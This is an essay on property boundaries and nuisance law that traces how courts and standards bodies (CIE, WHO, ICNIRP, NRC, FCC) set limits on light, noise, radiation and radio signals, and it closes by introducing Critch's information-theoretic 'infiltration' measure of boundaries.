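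Richard Epstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had urged the court to treat a server like land, making any unauthorised entry a trespass even if it did no harm. He expected most companies to keep accepting e-mail and links because they benefit from them, and to negotiate licences with anyone they shut out. Mark Lemley, of Berkeley, responded for a group of other professors with an objection much like the problem of Friedman's lamp. He said that hundreds of millions of internet users would need advance permission from everyone they wrote to and from every server owner along the way.

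The majority could apply the use test easily because a mail server has one main use, which its owner chose. A garden has no such main use, since one holder may grow beans in it, another may sleep in it and a third may watch the stars. A neighbour's floodlight that ruins the stargazing may leave the beans unaffected.

The test also misses crossings that leave every use intact. Suppose a stranger swims in a family's pool while they are abroad, and leaves it as clean as he found it. They have lost no use of the pool, but nearly everyone thinks he has intruded. The common law also treats this as trespass, as Claeys (2007) notes in *Jefferson Meets Coase*. A defender of the test can keep a strict rule for people and objects and apply the use test only to light, noise and signals, which is roughly what many courts do, but he then has to decide which rule covers dust.

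Claeys also discusses a more basic objection, that counting lost uses doesn't show which side is the intruder. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that in a conflict over the use of land, each side interferes with the other. In one of his cases, a man lit fires in his fireplace and a neighbour's wall kept the smoke from escaping. Coase said that the man with the fire was the sole cause of the trouble only if we take the wall for granted. Similarly, the bombers stopped the Causbys from raising chickens, but an order protecting the chickens would have stopped the bombers from using that runway.

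Claeys defends the traditional distinction between harming people and failing to benefit them, a distinction Coase's followers consider unhelpful. A defender of boundaries can add that the planes crossed the Causbys' boundary, while the chickens stayed on the Causbys' land. This seems a good reply when things cross in only one direction, but it is less useful when two neighbours each send noise and smoke to the other.

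### Whose use?

Rogers was recovering from severe sunstroke in a house near a Roman Catholic church. According to Petersen's summary of *Rogers v. Elliott*, Rogers had convulsions when Elliott, the church's custodian, rang its large bell. Rogers's doctor told Elliott he believed the noise was causing them. Elliott answered that he would keep ringing the bell whatever happened to Rogers, and he rang it again the next day.

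Writing for the Massachusetts court in *Rogers v. Elliott* (1888), Knowlton held that judges should decide whether a noise is a nuisance by its effect on people generally. He set aside people with unusually strong nerves or long experience of the noise, and those whose condition makes them painfully sensitive. He cited an earlier case, *Davis v. Sawyer*, in which the same court had judged a factory bell by its effect on "a person of ordinary sensibility to sound" and found it a nuisance. The church bell in *Rogers* was plainly an intrusion if what matters is whether this holder could use his own house, but nobody claimed that it seriously troubled ordinary people.

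Knowlton's main reason was that people need to know in advance what they may do. If the law depended on each neighbour's condition, a noisy factory might be lawful toward all the surrounding tenants except one. It might become unlawful when a guest arrived at a boarding house, or when an invalid had a bad night. He thought this uncertainty would "paralyze industrial enterprises".

This is a good argument for a fixed reference person, but it doesn't show that the person should be ordinary. A court could judge every bell by its effect on a patient with severe sunstroke, whether or not one lived nearby. The verdict wouldn't change when the tenants did, but the rule would silence most bells. Knowlton avoided this by making the right to be noisy depend on how much annoyance others "may reasonably be required to submit to" and on the importance of the business making the noise. He was therefore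 ranking churches and factories above the comfort of the few people who can't bear their noise. Most people would probably accept that ranking, though someone as sensitive as Rogers might not.

A defender could define *ordinary* uses as whatever a survey shows most people in the town do in their homes, and the law could protect those uses. The sleeper and the stargazer could agree on the survey's results but still disagree about whether a use deserves protection because it is common. A nurse who works nights and sleeps by day might ask why her neighbour's permission to drill at noon should depend on how many people share her hours. A rule that protects only common uses gives her loss no weight, even if it is written without reference to harm.

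The count also depends on how the surveyors describe each use. In *Amphitheaters v. Portland Meadows*, the earlier Oregon case that O'Connell discussed, a drive-in cinema sued a racetrack over its floodlights. The cinema's use of its land was very ordinary if described as entertaining paying customers, but rare if described as showing films on an outdoor screen that needs darkness. The court's refusal to protect the cinema makes sense only on the second description, though the light on the screen is the same on both. Likewise, the stargazer can be described as looking out of the window, as everybody does, or as practising amateur astronomy.

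Judges in nuisance cases often weigh other factors even when the loss of ordinary use is clear. Atanacio and Juanita Padilla had lived in their house in Bernalillo, New Mexico, for about twenty years when a plant that packaged bark and manure as soil conditioner opened roughly 600 feet away. Witnesses compared the smell to a dead animal, a pigpen and rotten fish. The smell kept the Padillas from cooking in summer or running their evaporative cooler, and after a few years they moved out.

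Nearly everyone cooks, so a test based only on interference with ordinary use would have decided the case for the Padillas. But as Minzner (1984) explained in *Padilla v. Lawrence*, the trial judge also had to find the operation of the plant unreasonable. The judge could do so if the harm outweighed the plant's usefulness, or if the harm was serious and paying for it wouldn't make the plant unworkable. Courts consider, among other factors, the social value that the law attaches to the disturbed use and how well that use suits the neighbourhood. The Padillas received $10,000 each. The plant stayed open because it employed at least thirty people and its owner had invested two million dollars in it.

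A purist could drop this weighing and keep the standard of ordinary use. He would get clear answers about smells that make cooking impossible and floodlights that make sleep impossible, because people need to eat and sleep whatever their values. This is the most persuasive part of the proposal. The standard helps less with the porch light, which prevents neither. Someone who has to buy thicker curtains can still sleep in her bedroom, so either she has lost nothing that counts or the rule has to protect her comfort there. If it protects comfort, someone must decide how much is enough, and the sleeper and the stargazer will disagree.

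Firstenberg, who sued his neighbour Monribot over her phone and Wi-Fi, described a greater loss than the Padillas'. He said he couldn't stay in his house for more than a few minutes without falling ill. He had asked Monribot to use a landline, replace her dimmer switches and turn off her Wi-Fi, and later offered her $10,000 to do so, but she refused.

Firstenberg lost in the New Mexico courts because he had no admissible evidence that electromagnetic fields can cause symptoms like his in anybody, as Sutin (2015) explained in *Firstenberg v. Monribot*. The trial judge had ruled that his experts weren't qualified to testify about the cause of his illness. His complaint about Monribot's phone also conflicted with federal safety standards for phones. The appeal judges therefore never had to decide how much protection an unusually sensitive person deserves when ordinary people don't react to routers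 like this.

People can settle the causation part of the use test without comparing interests. They can disagree about whether Firstenberg's comfort matters more than Monribot's phone calls and still agree on whether her phone made him ill. Requiring proof of causation also prevents some holders from getting the same veto as Hughes just because they dislike small crossings.

But Monribot's own expert was ready to testify that the symptoms were psychological. If they were, Firstenberg may really have been unable to live in his house because of what he believed about the house next door. A defender of the use test would need to explain why losing the use of a house in that way doesn't count. Knowlton described a New Jersey case that raised the same difficulty. A man who lived beside an undertaker could see the staff washing boxes that had held dead bodies, and the sight caused him great discomfort.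 The judge dismissed his complaint because the yard would not have affected all reasonable people alike, applying the same ordinary-person standard to feelings about death rather than to hearing.

### Live and let live

The ordinary person may seem a less arbitrary standard if ordinary uses are the ones everybody makes. The English judge George Bramwell defended it on this ground in *Bamford v. Turnley* (1862), a case about a man whose brick-burning sent smoke and smells to his neighbour. Bramwell thought people may burn weeds, empty cesspools and make noise while repairing their houses, provided they show some consideration, and he called this a rule of "live and let live". A man who puts up with his neighbour's bonfire today will light his own next month, and both are better off than if each had to ask permission.

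Brick burning fell outside the rule because it wasn't a common and ordinary use of land, and Bramwell didn't accept that its benefit to the public excused it. If the bricks were worth more than the neighbour's comfort, the brickmaker could compensate him and still be better off.

This argument holds that each person's freedom to make smoke compensates him for breathing other people's, so unlike Torpman's appeal to silent consent, it doesn't require anyone to have agreed. Epstein developed the idea in 1979, in *Nuisance Law*, long before he argued for inviolable servers. He began with a strict rule that any physical invasion of a neighbour's land calls for a remedy unless something excuses it. He then made an exception for small invasions that meet four conditions: lawsuits over them would be expensive, neighbours could not easily bargain about them, the rights at stake are worth little, and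 everyone gets roughly equal compensation in kind. Porch lights on a normal street seem to meet all four.

Epstein openly described this exception as a utilitarian limit on rights. He had to include the condition about value because equal exchange alone would excuse far too much. If two feuding families break each other's arms equally often, the harm is reciprocal, but nobody thinks that makes it permissible. Bramwell likewise defended mutual nuisances only where they were comparatively trifling. Both men therefore judged the size of the harm before considering whether it was reciprocal.

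Two philosophers sympathetic to self-ownership have tried to build the exception into the right itself. Eric Mack argues that rights exist so that people can live their own lives, and must leave everyone enough "elbow room" to do so. If people could hardly move without violating someone's rights, those rights would be too broad. Ben Bryan proposes a *duty-sensitive* form of self-ownership, in which the extent of a person's rights depends partly on how heavily the matching duties would burden others. People can do almost everything they want without taking anyone's kidney, but they would have to live in the dark if they had a duty never to let light leave the house.

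On Bryan's approach, then, the kidney and the porch light differ regardless of how much each crossing hurts the holder. This is an advantage over Sobel's multiplier, since a holder doesn't gain more power over his neighbours by hating light more than they do. But someone still has to decide which duties are too heavy and how much room to act is enough. A pianist and a lover of silence would disagree about whether a duty to keep quiet after eight is heavy, much as people disagreed about what Mulkeen's normal life includes.

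Reciprocity also becomes hard to assess when people's exposures differ. Suppose ten households on a street each burn leaves twice a year. A fire is worth $30 to the household that lights it, and its smoke costs each of the other nine $1. Each household then gains $60 a year from its own fires and loses $18 to its neighbours' smoke, so all of them do better than under a ban.

Now suppose that a child in one house has asthma, and each neighbour's fire costs that family $50. They may still light two fires and they still breathe the smoke of eighteen, exactly like everyone else, but they now bear a cost of $900 for a benefit of at most $60. Whether the arrangement is reciprocal depends on whether one counts fires or costs. People who disagree about harm can count fires together, but the count gives the family nothing except permission to make more smoke. Counting costs would protect them, but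 only by putting a value on the child's asthma. (Even a count of smoke particles would come out unequal for a house at the downwind end of the street, which gets everybody's smoke and sends its own over empty fields.)

Some of the court decisions fit reciprocity fairly well. The Causbys did not fly aircraft over anyone else's land, and the Padillas' kitchen presumably did not bother the people at the soil plant. Intel connected its system to the internet and let its employees use it for personal messages, so it could hardly expect to receive only mail it wanted. Even Firstenberg relied on his neighbour's property. His electric meter was on the outside wall of Monribot's house, and when she tried to make him remove it, the courts let it stay because people can't reasonably enjoy a house without electricity.

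The church bell is a worse fit because Rogers rang no bell of his own and, while he lay ill, got nothing in return for his convulsions. The argument that he had made his share of noise when he was well, and would do so again if he recovered, is fair for someone with a passing illness but not for someone who is sensitive to noise all his life.

New activities raise a different problem because they begin before people have a custom of tolerating them. By 1946 the Supreme Court could call the aeroplane "part of the modern environment of life" and expect people to bear its usual inconveniences, but the first pilots to cross farmland could not have said that the farmers did the same to them. If only customary crossings are permissible, the first household on a gas-lit street to install electric light wrongs its neighbours and the hundredth does not, although both send out the same light.

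A judge could avoid this result by describing the new activity more broadly. Electric light is then another way of lighting a house, which people have always done, but so is a floodlight. Judge Madden, who dissented when the Causbys' case was before a lower court, made this kind of comparison. He said that farm chickens had to get over their alarm at the noise of a tractor starting in the next shed, and that people should treat planes no differently. A bomber at 83 feet resembles a tractor in being loud and useful, but much less in its effect on whether the chickens survive. Anyone who chooses which of these features is important is already deciding which harms matter.

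Another possible test is whether everyone would gain in the long run if everyone were free to do the new thing. A delivery drone that passes 50 feet above a garden might meet this test once most households order their shopping by drone. But to find out, someone would have to predict how many drones will fly, who will live under the busiest routes, and how much those people will mind the noise. Black thought that judges lacked the techniques and staff to answer such questions, and that Congress should deal with them. The majority in *Causby* also relied partly on regulators, treating the air above the government's minimum safe altitude as public. For airliners, that altitude was 500 feet by day and 1,000 feet at night.

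## How are numerical limits for light, noise, air and radio waves chosen?

Neighbours can measure light with a meter without knowing how anyone feels about it, just as a pilot can check his altitude without knowing how the people below feel about planes. A meter at a bedroom window shows the same reading whether the person inside wants to sleep or look at the stars. If a rule treated light above a set level as an intrusion and permitted anything below it, a court could apply the rule without considering how the light affected sleep or stargazing.

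Numerical limits exist for most of the things that cross property lines, and the bodies that issue them often explain how they chose them. These bodies don't claim to avoid judgments about harm, so pointing out such judgments isn't a criticism. But anyone who wants to use one of these numbers to defend a rule against crossing boundaries needs to know how much of it comes from physics or biology and how much from someone's view of which harms matter.

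### Light at a window

The International Commission on Illumination (CIE, from its French name) brings together lighting specialists from about 40 countries. Its *Guide on the Limitation of the Effects of Obtrusive Light* (2017) recommends limits meant to keep the effects of outdoor lighting "within tolerable levels". The limits are advisory, but a planning authority can turn limits of this kind into conditions for a new building.

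The committee that wrote the guide considered residents, travellers, sightseers and astronomers separately, and used several measures of light. Illuminance, measured in lux, is the amount of visible light that falls on a surface such as a window. Luminous intensity describes how strongly a lamp shines in a particular direction, such as towards someone's house. Veiling luminance describes the haze that glare spreads across a driver's view. Other measures describe how much light goes up into the sky.

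A guide that limits both illuminance at windows and upward light addresses the concerns of both sleepers and stargazers, but they can still disagree about how strict each limit should be. A town that sets strict limits on upward light and lenient ones at windows favours stargazers, even though it measures what both groups care about.

The levels also depend on the district and the hour. CIE sorts districts into environmental zones, from E0 (darkest) to E4 (brightest, such as busy city centres), and allows more light in the brighter zones. It recommends lower limits after an evening curfew. The *environmental zone* entry in CIE's vocabulary of lighting terms refers to the activities that "take place or are planned" in an area. Local authorities decide which zone a street belongs to. The British *Guidance Notes for the Reduction of Obstrusive Lights* (2024) advise them to specify the zones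 in their development plans, and note that they can impose curfew hours on new developments.

The same lamp can therefore be acceptable in a city but too bright in a village, or acceptable at nine in the evening but too bright at midnight. The limit changes with how people nearby are likely to be using the dark, even though the walls of the house stay in the same place, so these limits are a numerical version of the test of ordinary use. A night-time curfew does little for a nurse who works nights and sleeps by day.

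The porch light emits 3 watts of visible light, or roughly 900 lumens, a unit that weights light by how well the human eye sees it. With nothing in between, a window 100 metres away would receive about 0.007 lux, much less than the light of a full moon. A window 10 metres away would receive about 0.7 lux, a few times as much as from a full moon. Physics doesn't determine what the limit should be, so a town would have to choose one. If it chose 1 lux, the lamp would exceed the limit only at windows within about 8.5 metres, and nearly all of the 31,000 people who might see the lamp would have no grounds for complaint under it.

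An earlier American project, by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), began with a meeting to define the problem of light trespass and rank its sources by seriousness. The team of engineers collected questionnaires from the participants, from members of a roadway-lighting committee and from representatives of power companies, and used the answers to plan research into which features of a lamp cause trouble. It then proposed four zones, with recommended light levels before and after a curfew. Starting with a meeting and a questionnaire seems reasonable, but it meant the team asked people which lights were worst before it measured anything, so a judgment of harm guided even its choice of what to measure.

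### How many people may a road annoy?

The World Health Organization (WHO) explains its numbers much more fully. In its *Environmental Noise Guidelines for the European Region* (2018), a panel of experts strongly recommends keeping road traffic noise below 53 decibels, measured outdoors as a long-term average.

That average includes some judgments. Technicians first weight each frequency by how well human ears hear it. They then add 5 decibels to evening noise and 10 to night noise before averaging over the whole day. Since 10 decibels is a tenfold increase in sound energy, a lorry that passes at three in the morning counts as much as ten identical lorries at noon. The night penalty is reasonable because most people are asleep then, but no one could derive it from the sound alone.

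The panel based the level on published studies that relate noise to harm. It checked which of these relationships were reliable and identified the lowest noise levels in the studies. It then decided the smallest increase in each harm that mattered, and used the relationships to find the noise level at which that increase occurred. The lowest of these levels became the guideline.

The panel said it used expert judgment to decide which increases mattered. It chose a 5% rise in new cases of ischaemic heart disease (caused by poor blood supply to the heart), a 10% rise in new cases of high blood pressure, and a one-month delay in children's reading. It set the limit for annoyance at 10% of people being highly annoyed and the limit for sleep at 3% being highly disturbed, and it accepted no hearing loss.

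The panel also used *disability weights*, which range from 0 (no disability) to 1 (the maximum), to choose its measures of harm. These weights come from large surveys in which people rank conditions by how much they limit a person's abilities. Heart disease has a weight of 0.405, highly disturbed sleep 0.07, and high annoyance 0.02. The panel cited the last two weights to explain why it would tolerate a larger share of annoyed people than of people who sleep badly. A boundary-based rule is supposed to avoid ranking harms in this way.

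For road traffic, the 5% rise in heart disease occurs at 59.3 decibels, and the share of highly annoyed people reaches 10% at 53.3. The panel rounded the lower figure to 53, so the guideline for road noise depends on annoyance, which by the panel's own weights is about a twentieth as bad as heart disease. Someone who considered annoyance too minor for a health body to address could have used the same studies to set the limit at 59. That limit would allow six decibels more, or about four times as much sound energy, which is roughly the effect of quadrupling a street's traffic.

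The panel might also have chosen other benchmarks. It first considered 5% for disturbed sleep, then chose 3%. It considered lowering the benchmark for heart disease to 1%, since a 5% rise would mean several thousand extra cases a year in a country of 20 million, but kept 5% after a long discussion. A 1% benchmark would have made little difference to the limit for road noise. In the studies, the risk of heart disease rose by 8% for every 10 decibels above 53, so a 1% rise occurs at just over 54 decibels, still above the level the panel had derived from annoyance.

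WHO's night guideline for road noise, 45 decibels, is the level at which about 3% of people report highly disturbed sleep. In 2009, a group of WHO experts had recommended 40 decibels at night for noise from all sources. Both the evidence and the aim changed between the two recommendations. The 2009 group wanted to protect everyone, including children, the elderly and the chronically ill. The later panel looked for a level above which it was confident of harm, and warned that its values "might not lead to full protection of the population". This difference in aim could have led to different limits even if the evidence had been the same.

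The panel also treated the reference person in an unusual way. Using 25 studies of road noise with 34,112 participants, it counted how many people were annoyed instead of asking whether an ordinary person would be. Rogers, whose convulsions Knowlton's court disregarded, would count in such a survey, but only as one of the 10% who are highly annoyed. The survey avoids deciding whose annoyance is reasonable, but the panel must then decide how many highly annoyed people are too many.

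WHO's panel noted that factors other than sound may explain up to a third of the variation in the annoyance people report. These include a person's sensitivity to noise, attitude towards its source, and belief that the authorities have behaved badly. If a council broke a promise to residents, they would presumably find a road more annoying even if traffic stayed the same.

LAANC (2018), a group concerned with aircraft noise at Heathrow, quotes the WHO panel as recommending that aircraft noise be kept below 45 decibels. That is 8 decibels lower than for roads, so planes reach the guideline with about a sixth as much sound energy. A limit based only on how much sound crosses a fence would be the same for both, but WHO's is stricter for aircraft because people tend to find aircraft noise more annoying than road noise at the same level.

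This doesn't make 53 decibels a bad guideline. The panel showed its reasoning, so a reader who thinks 10% is too many can look up the noise level that corresponds to 5%. WHO also advises governments to consider costs, feasibility and people's preferences before they write a guideline into law. A legal noise limit therefore usually reflects further judgments about how much quiet is worth.

### One degree, divided by fifty

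Limits on exposure to radio waves look more promising for a defender of boundaries, because nobody finds a radio wave annoying in itself. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), a scientific body, recommends limits that cover phones, Wi-Fi and broadcasting. Its *Guidelines for Limiting Exposure to Electromagnetic Fields (100 kHz to 300 GHz)* (2020) measure whole-body exposure as the power the body absorbs per kilogram.

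Radio waves of these frequencies affect the body mainly by heating it. Their electric field makes water molecules turn and charged particles move, and these bump into their neighbours and warm the tissue. ICNIRP therefore looked for the smallest rise in deep body temperature that could be harmful. It found harm only at rises above 1 °C, but found no clear evidence of exactly where harm begins. It adopted 1 °C as a cautious figure, taken from guidelines for people who work in hot places.

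A healthy person's temperature can vary by as much as 1 °C over a day, and ICNIRP says that normal responses to such a rise, like sweating, are not harmful in themselves. It also notes that a little extra heat is pleasant for someone who is cold. A rise of one degree is therefore not itself an injury, though injury becomes a reasonable worry beyond that point.

Models suggest that an adult would have to absorb about 6 watts per kilogram for at least an hour to produce that rise. Because there are few measurements, ICNIRP used a lower figure of 4 watts per kilogram, averaged over half an hour. It divided this by 10 to get a limit of 0.4 for trained workers, and by 50 to get a limit of 0.08 for the general public.

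ICNIRP says it uses a factor of 10 because the science is uncertain, people differ in how well they get rid of heat, and some will be exposed while working hard or in hot weather. The public gets a larger factor because people who don't know about an exposure can't do anything to reduce it. The public also includes children and people in poor health, and ICNIRP counts a fetus as a member of the public even if the mother is a trained worker.

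These are good reasons for a margin, but they don't determine its size. Someone who cared more about cheap phone networks might choose a factor of 30, and someone more anxious about health might choose 100. ICNIRP acknowledges that the uncertainty about whole-body exposure has shrunk since its 1998 guidelines, which would justify smaller factors. It kept the old ones because it thought stable limits were worth more than small corrections, which is a judgment about convenience for the people who use the limits rather than about body temperature.

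The public limit leaves ordinary devices a great deal of room. A person at rest generates about 1 watt of heat per kilogram, and a runner about 12, so the limit allows radio waves to add about 8% to the body's own heat at rest. If a 70-kilogram neighbour somehow absorbed the whole tenth of a watt that the Wi-Fi router emits, she would receive 0.0014 watts per kilogram, about one fifty-sixth of the limit. (ICNIRP sets separate limits for heat concentrated in one part of the body, which matter more for a phone held against the head.)

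The sleeper and the stargazer could probably agree on this limit more easily than on any limit for lamps, since neither wants to overheat. Almost everybody wants to avoid that harm, so people who disagree about much else can accept the limit. But they agree only about that harm, and their agreement would end as soon as someone like Firstenberg asked for protection from something besides heat.

ICNIRP's answer to Firstenberg is that it counts only "substantiated" effects, which generally means that other researchers have confirmed them independently, in good studies that fit current scientific understanding. It also looked for harms at low levels of exposure, and did not exclude them just because their mechanism was unknown. This standard of evidence is easier to defend than Rothbard's proof beyond reasonable doubt. It still leaves people with unconfirmed symptoms at risk of harm that science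 has not yet recognized, though in Firstenberg's case that risk is probably small.

### When no dose is known to be safe

For radio waves, ICNIRP could start from an exposure that seems to do no harm. Regulators have no such starting point for ionizing radiation, which has enough energy to knock electrons off atoms and can cause cancer. Most rely on the *linear no-threshold model*, which assumes that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, down to zero.

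Suppose each millirem (a unit of dose) adds a one in two million chance of dying of cancer. If 20,000 people near a plant each receive 100 millirem a year, each year's exposure will eventually kill one of them on average. At 10 millirem, it will kill one for every ten years of exposure, and at 1 millirem, one for every hundred years. On this assumption, risk falls in proportion to dose and doesn't abruptly become trivial at any point, so studying the relationship more closely can't identify the right limit. Scientists can estimate how many deaths each limit would cause, but someone has to decide how many are acceptable in exchange for electricity or X-rays.

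Setting the limit at zero would not avoid this decision, since people themselves give off a little radiation, as Rothbard noted.

The United States has used two rules together to limit radiation doses. The first is an ordinary threshold, a cap that for members of the public is 100 millirem a year, according to KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power*. The second, known as ALARA, requires hospitals, nuclear plants and other users of radioactive material to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" below the cap. Under ALARA every dose counts, however small, but a plant need not prevent one at an unreasonable cost. ALARA is therefore a little like Sobel's proposal to weigh small harms against the good they make possible, though it has no fixed multiplier.

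In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider the linear model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits in their place. The NRC had defended the model in *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021), when it denied three petitions to abandon it.

The NRC proposed its new rules on 1 July 2026. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains that the commission considered adopting a dose below which radiation would officially be safe, but concluded that the evidence does not support one. It kept the linear model as the best available and proposed to drop ALARA, which it said had left too much to subjective judgment. Instead, operators would follow a "graded approach", taking stricter precautions as doses approach the cap. The existing dose limits for workers and the public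 would stay the same (NRC, 2026).

Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, says in The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) that the NRC was right to reaffirm that no level of exposure is safe. But he objects that without ALARA, workers and the public could receive higher doses "just to save the nuclear industry money". The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, replies that the change makes the rules clearer without lowering the standard of safety. KIRO 7 reports that the commission also expects doses to stay far below the cap, partly because work in areas of higher radiation is slow and expensive.

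Lyman and the commission agree on how risk relates to dose, but disagree about what to do with doses below 100 millirem. More science might not settle this dispute. Discovering a safe dose could narrow it considerably, because both sides could then agree to permit everything below that dose. The executive order seems to have been written in the hope of finding one, but the NRC could not.

The proposal also shows that one quantity can have several thresholds with different purposes. ANS's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* reports that the NRC wants to raise its dose limits for effluent, the liquid and gas that plants release. An NRC staff member quoted by ASNT (2026) said that operators must report effluent once it reaches 25 millirem, but must still record and monitor smaller releases "down to zero".

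The Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors, has already dropped ALARA. The NRC took comments on its proposal until 31 August. Speakers at a meeting on the changes expected the final rules in November 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics.

Fine particles in the air raise the same difficulty. They come from engines, fires and factories, are small enough to travel deep into the lungs, and increase the risk of heart and lung disease. Researchers have not found a concentration below which they are harmless to everybody. A regulator therefore has to decide how much extra disease is too much, however precisely it can measure the particles. WHO's noise panel likened its benchmark of a 5 to 10% rise in heart disease to the reasoning in WHO's guidelines for fine particles.

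An air-quality limit also applies to the total pollution in a place, not to any one person's contribution. In Freiman's example, a driver's exhaust drifts into a neighbour's lungs. The driver can't tell from a citywide reading whether his own particles are intrusions. This problem is separate from that of many small sources adding up.

### The edge of a radio licence

The closest thing to a working boundary-based rule for invisible crossings concerns interference between radio systems, not harm to bodies. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gives a phone company exclusive use of certain frequencies inside a given area. The company's signals spread into neighbouring areas, where another company may be using the same frequencies. For many licences, the FCC therefore limits the signal's *field strength* (the strength of the wave's electric field) at the border.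 A company may exceed the limit only if its neighbour agrees.

This works much as Rothbard and Nozick might have wished. The licence has a definite boundary, and an instrument can detect what crosses it. The neighbour doesn't have to prove that any customer lost a call, and the company that sent the signal can't defend itself by arguing that its network is useful. Consent can also make a crossing permissible in practice, because each company has only a few neighbours and knows who they are, whereas the owner of a lamp would have to find and ask 31,000 people.

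If the limit were zero, neither company could put a mast anywhere near the border, and people who live there would have no service. A very high limit would also leave them without service, because the two signals would interfere with each other. Engineers can work out how many calls would be lost on each side at each level, given the kind of phones and masts in use. The FCC then has to decide how much coverage one side can fairly lose to improve coverage on the other.

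That choice is fairly easy when both companies run the same kind of network. A limit then restricts and protects each of them about equally, and they can agree on a better one if it is badly chosen. The choice is harder when the neighbours differ. A radio telescope transmits almost nothing and needs very little interference to detect faint signals from space, so a limit that suits two phone companies would ruin its observations while barely restricting the phone company next door. Much as in the stargazer's case, someone has to decide how much astronomy is worth.

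Interference can also come from another frequency. A cheap receiver may fail to filter out a strong signal in the neighbouring band, even though the transmitter has stayed within its licence. As in Coase's cases, one can blame either the transmitter's strong signal or the receiver's poor filtering. International radio regulations don't settle which is at fault, because they define *harmful interference* as interference that endangers a safety service or seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts other radio services. *Seriously* is as vague as *substantial* in the law of nuisance, and the parties usually learn what it means only after one of them has built a network.

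An advisory council of engineers proposed that the FCC use *harm claim thresholds* instead. For each licence, the regulator would state in advance how strong a signal the licensee has to tolerate from other people's transmitters, both on its own frequencies and on nearby ones. Suppose the threshold allows a certain field strength at up to 5% of the places in the licence area. If measurements show that strength at 3% of them, the licensee has no claim, even if half its customers can't make a call. It can buy better filters or pay the neighbour to turn the signal down. At 8%, the licensee may complain, but it still has to show that the interference is harmful.

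The threshold thus keeps most disputes from reaching the question of harm. It also prevents a licensee with poor receivers from using their sensitivity to silence everyone nearby, as Hughes could with his dread of contaminants, because the threshold doesn't depend on how the licensee's equipment reacts. The regulator doesn't need to define a reasonable receiver when a dispute arises, or tell companies which receivers to buy.

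Choosing the level still requires considering receivers. The table compares the two radio rules with the limits on light, noise and radiation.

| What crosses | Measure | Level | How the level is derived | Where a judgment of harm enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamplight (CIE) | Lux at a property, with other measures for glare and the sky | Varies by zone and hour | A committee recommends what people can tolerate | Deciding what is tolerable, for which activities |
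| Road noise (WHO) | Average decibels, with penalties for evening and night | 53 decibels | The point at which 10% of people are highly annoyed | Counting annoyance, and choosing 10% |
| Radio waves that heat the body (ICNIRP) | Watts absorbed per kilogram | 0.08 for the public | The power that warms the body by 1 °C, divided by 50 | Choosing the harm to prevent and the margin |
| Ionizing radiation (KIRO 7) | Millirem a year | 100 for the public | A cap on a risk with no known safe dose | Deciding how much cancer risk is acceptable |
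| Fine particles | Weight of particles in a cubic metre of air | Set by each regulator | A point on a curve with no known safe dose | Deciding how much disease is acceptable |
| Signals at a licence's edge | Field strength at the border | Set for each band | An estimate of what networks on both sides can bear | Dividing lost coverage between the neighbours |
| Signals under a harm claim threshold | Field strength at a stated share of places | Set for each licence | An estimate of what receivers should be able to bear | Deciding which receivers deserve protection |

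In the last row, the regulator might set the level so that every receiver now in use keeps working. That protects people who own old or badly made equipment, but makes it harder to start a new service nearby. Or it might set the level by what a good modern receiver can tolerate, which makes new services easier to start but gives older and poorer receivers less protection. Engineers can estimate what a better filter costs and how many receivers would fail without one, but they can't tell from those facts alone whether a new phone network is worth the trouble it causes owners of old radios.

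The choice of threshold is least controversial when the licensee also owns the receivers or supplies them to its customers. The losses are then mostly commercial, and the licensee can replace its equipment as it ages. But television sets and satellite-navigation receivers belong to millions of people who hold no licence and never agreed to any threshold. If their receivers stop working, nobody can upgrade them all or bargain on their owners' behalf.

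The comparison with the phone company is even weaker for bodies and homes. A company can read the threshold before it bids for a licence and offer less if it would have to put up with strong signals, so its agreement to the level is real. Someone who buys a house beside a noisy road may get a similar discount, but Rogers could not have made his nerves less sensitive, and his doctor could not have filtered out the sound of the bell.

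## Can a measure of information flow supply the threshold?

Lux, decibels and watts per kilogram each suit one kind of crossing, and the organizations that set limits in these units first had to decide which harm to prevent. A boundary-based rule would do better with a measure that covers every kind of crossing and doesn't start from a particular harm. Information might be such a measure, since light, noise, a germ and a knife can all carry information from a person's surroundings into the person. Engineers measure information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

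Andrew Critch, the AI-safety researcher who calls boundaries objective, defines such a measure in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). He calls it *infiltration*: the information that reaches a living system's inside or its actions from the environment without passing through its perceptions. He wanted a definition of a boundary that would help with problems such as confining an AI system, or stopping it from interfering when people try to correct it. But a rule that forbade infiltration above a certain number of bits would be a boundary-based rule with a threshold, and its wording would not mention harm.

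### Inside, outside and what lies between

Critch divides the state of the world at each moment into four parts. The inside of the living system is V, for *viscera*, and the environment is E. The boundary between them consists of P, the perceptions, which the environment mostly controls, and A, the actions, which the inside mostly controls. When a woman reads by a lamp, the lamp belongs to E, the light on her retinas to P, her thoughts about the book to V, and the movement of her hand as she turns the page to A. The four parts cover everything without overlapping, though they needn't be separate regions of space.

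If the boundary were perfect, the environment would affect the inside only through perceptions, and the inside would affect the environment only through actions. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (Lakin, 2023) gives the example of shining a light at someone. The light activates the eyes, which then send information to the brain. Statisticians call this kind of boundary a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables such that anyone who knows their values can't predict the inside any better by also looking at the outside.

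Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the leak with *conditional mutual information*. The expression I(X; Y | Z) stands for the average number of bits that Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z. Using a prime for the next moment, the infiltration at any one moment is

I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P).

An observer who knows everything about the holder's inside, actions and perceptions can try to predict her inside and actions a moment later. Infiltration is how much his prediction would improve if he could also see the environment. Critch combines the values for all moments into one number, for example by averaging them or taking the largest. A matching quantity, *exfiltration*, measures what leaks out without passing through the holder's actions, as when somebody reads her mind.

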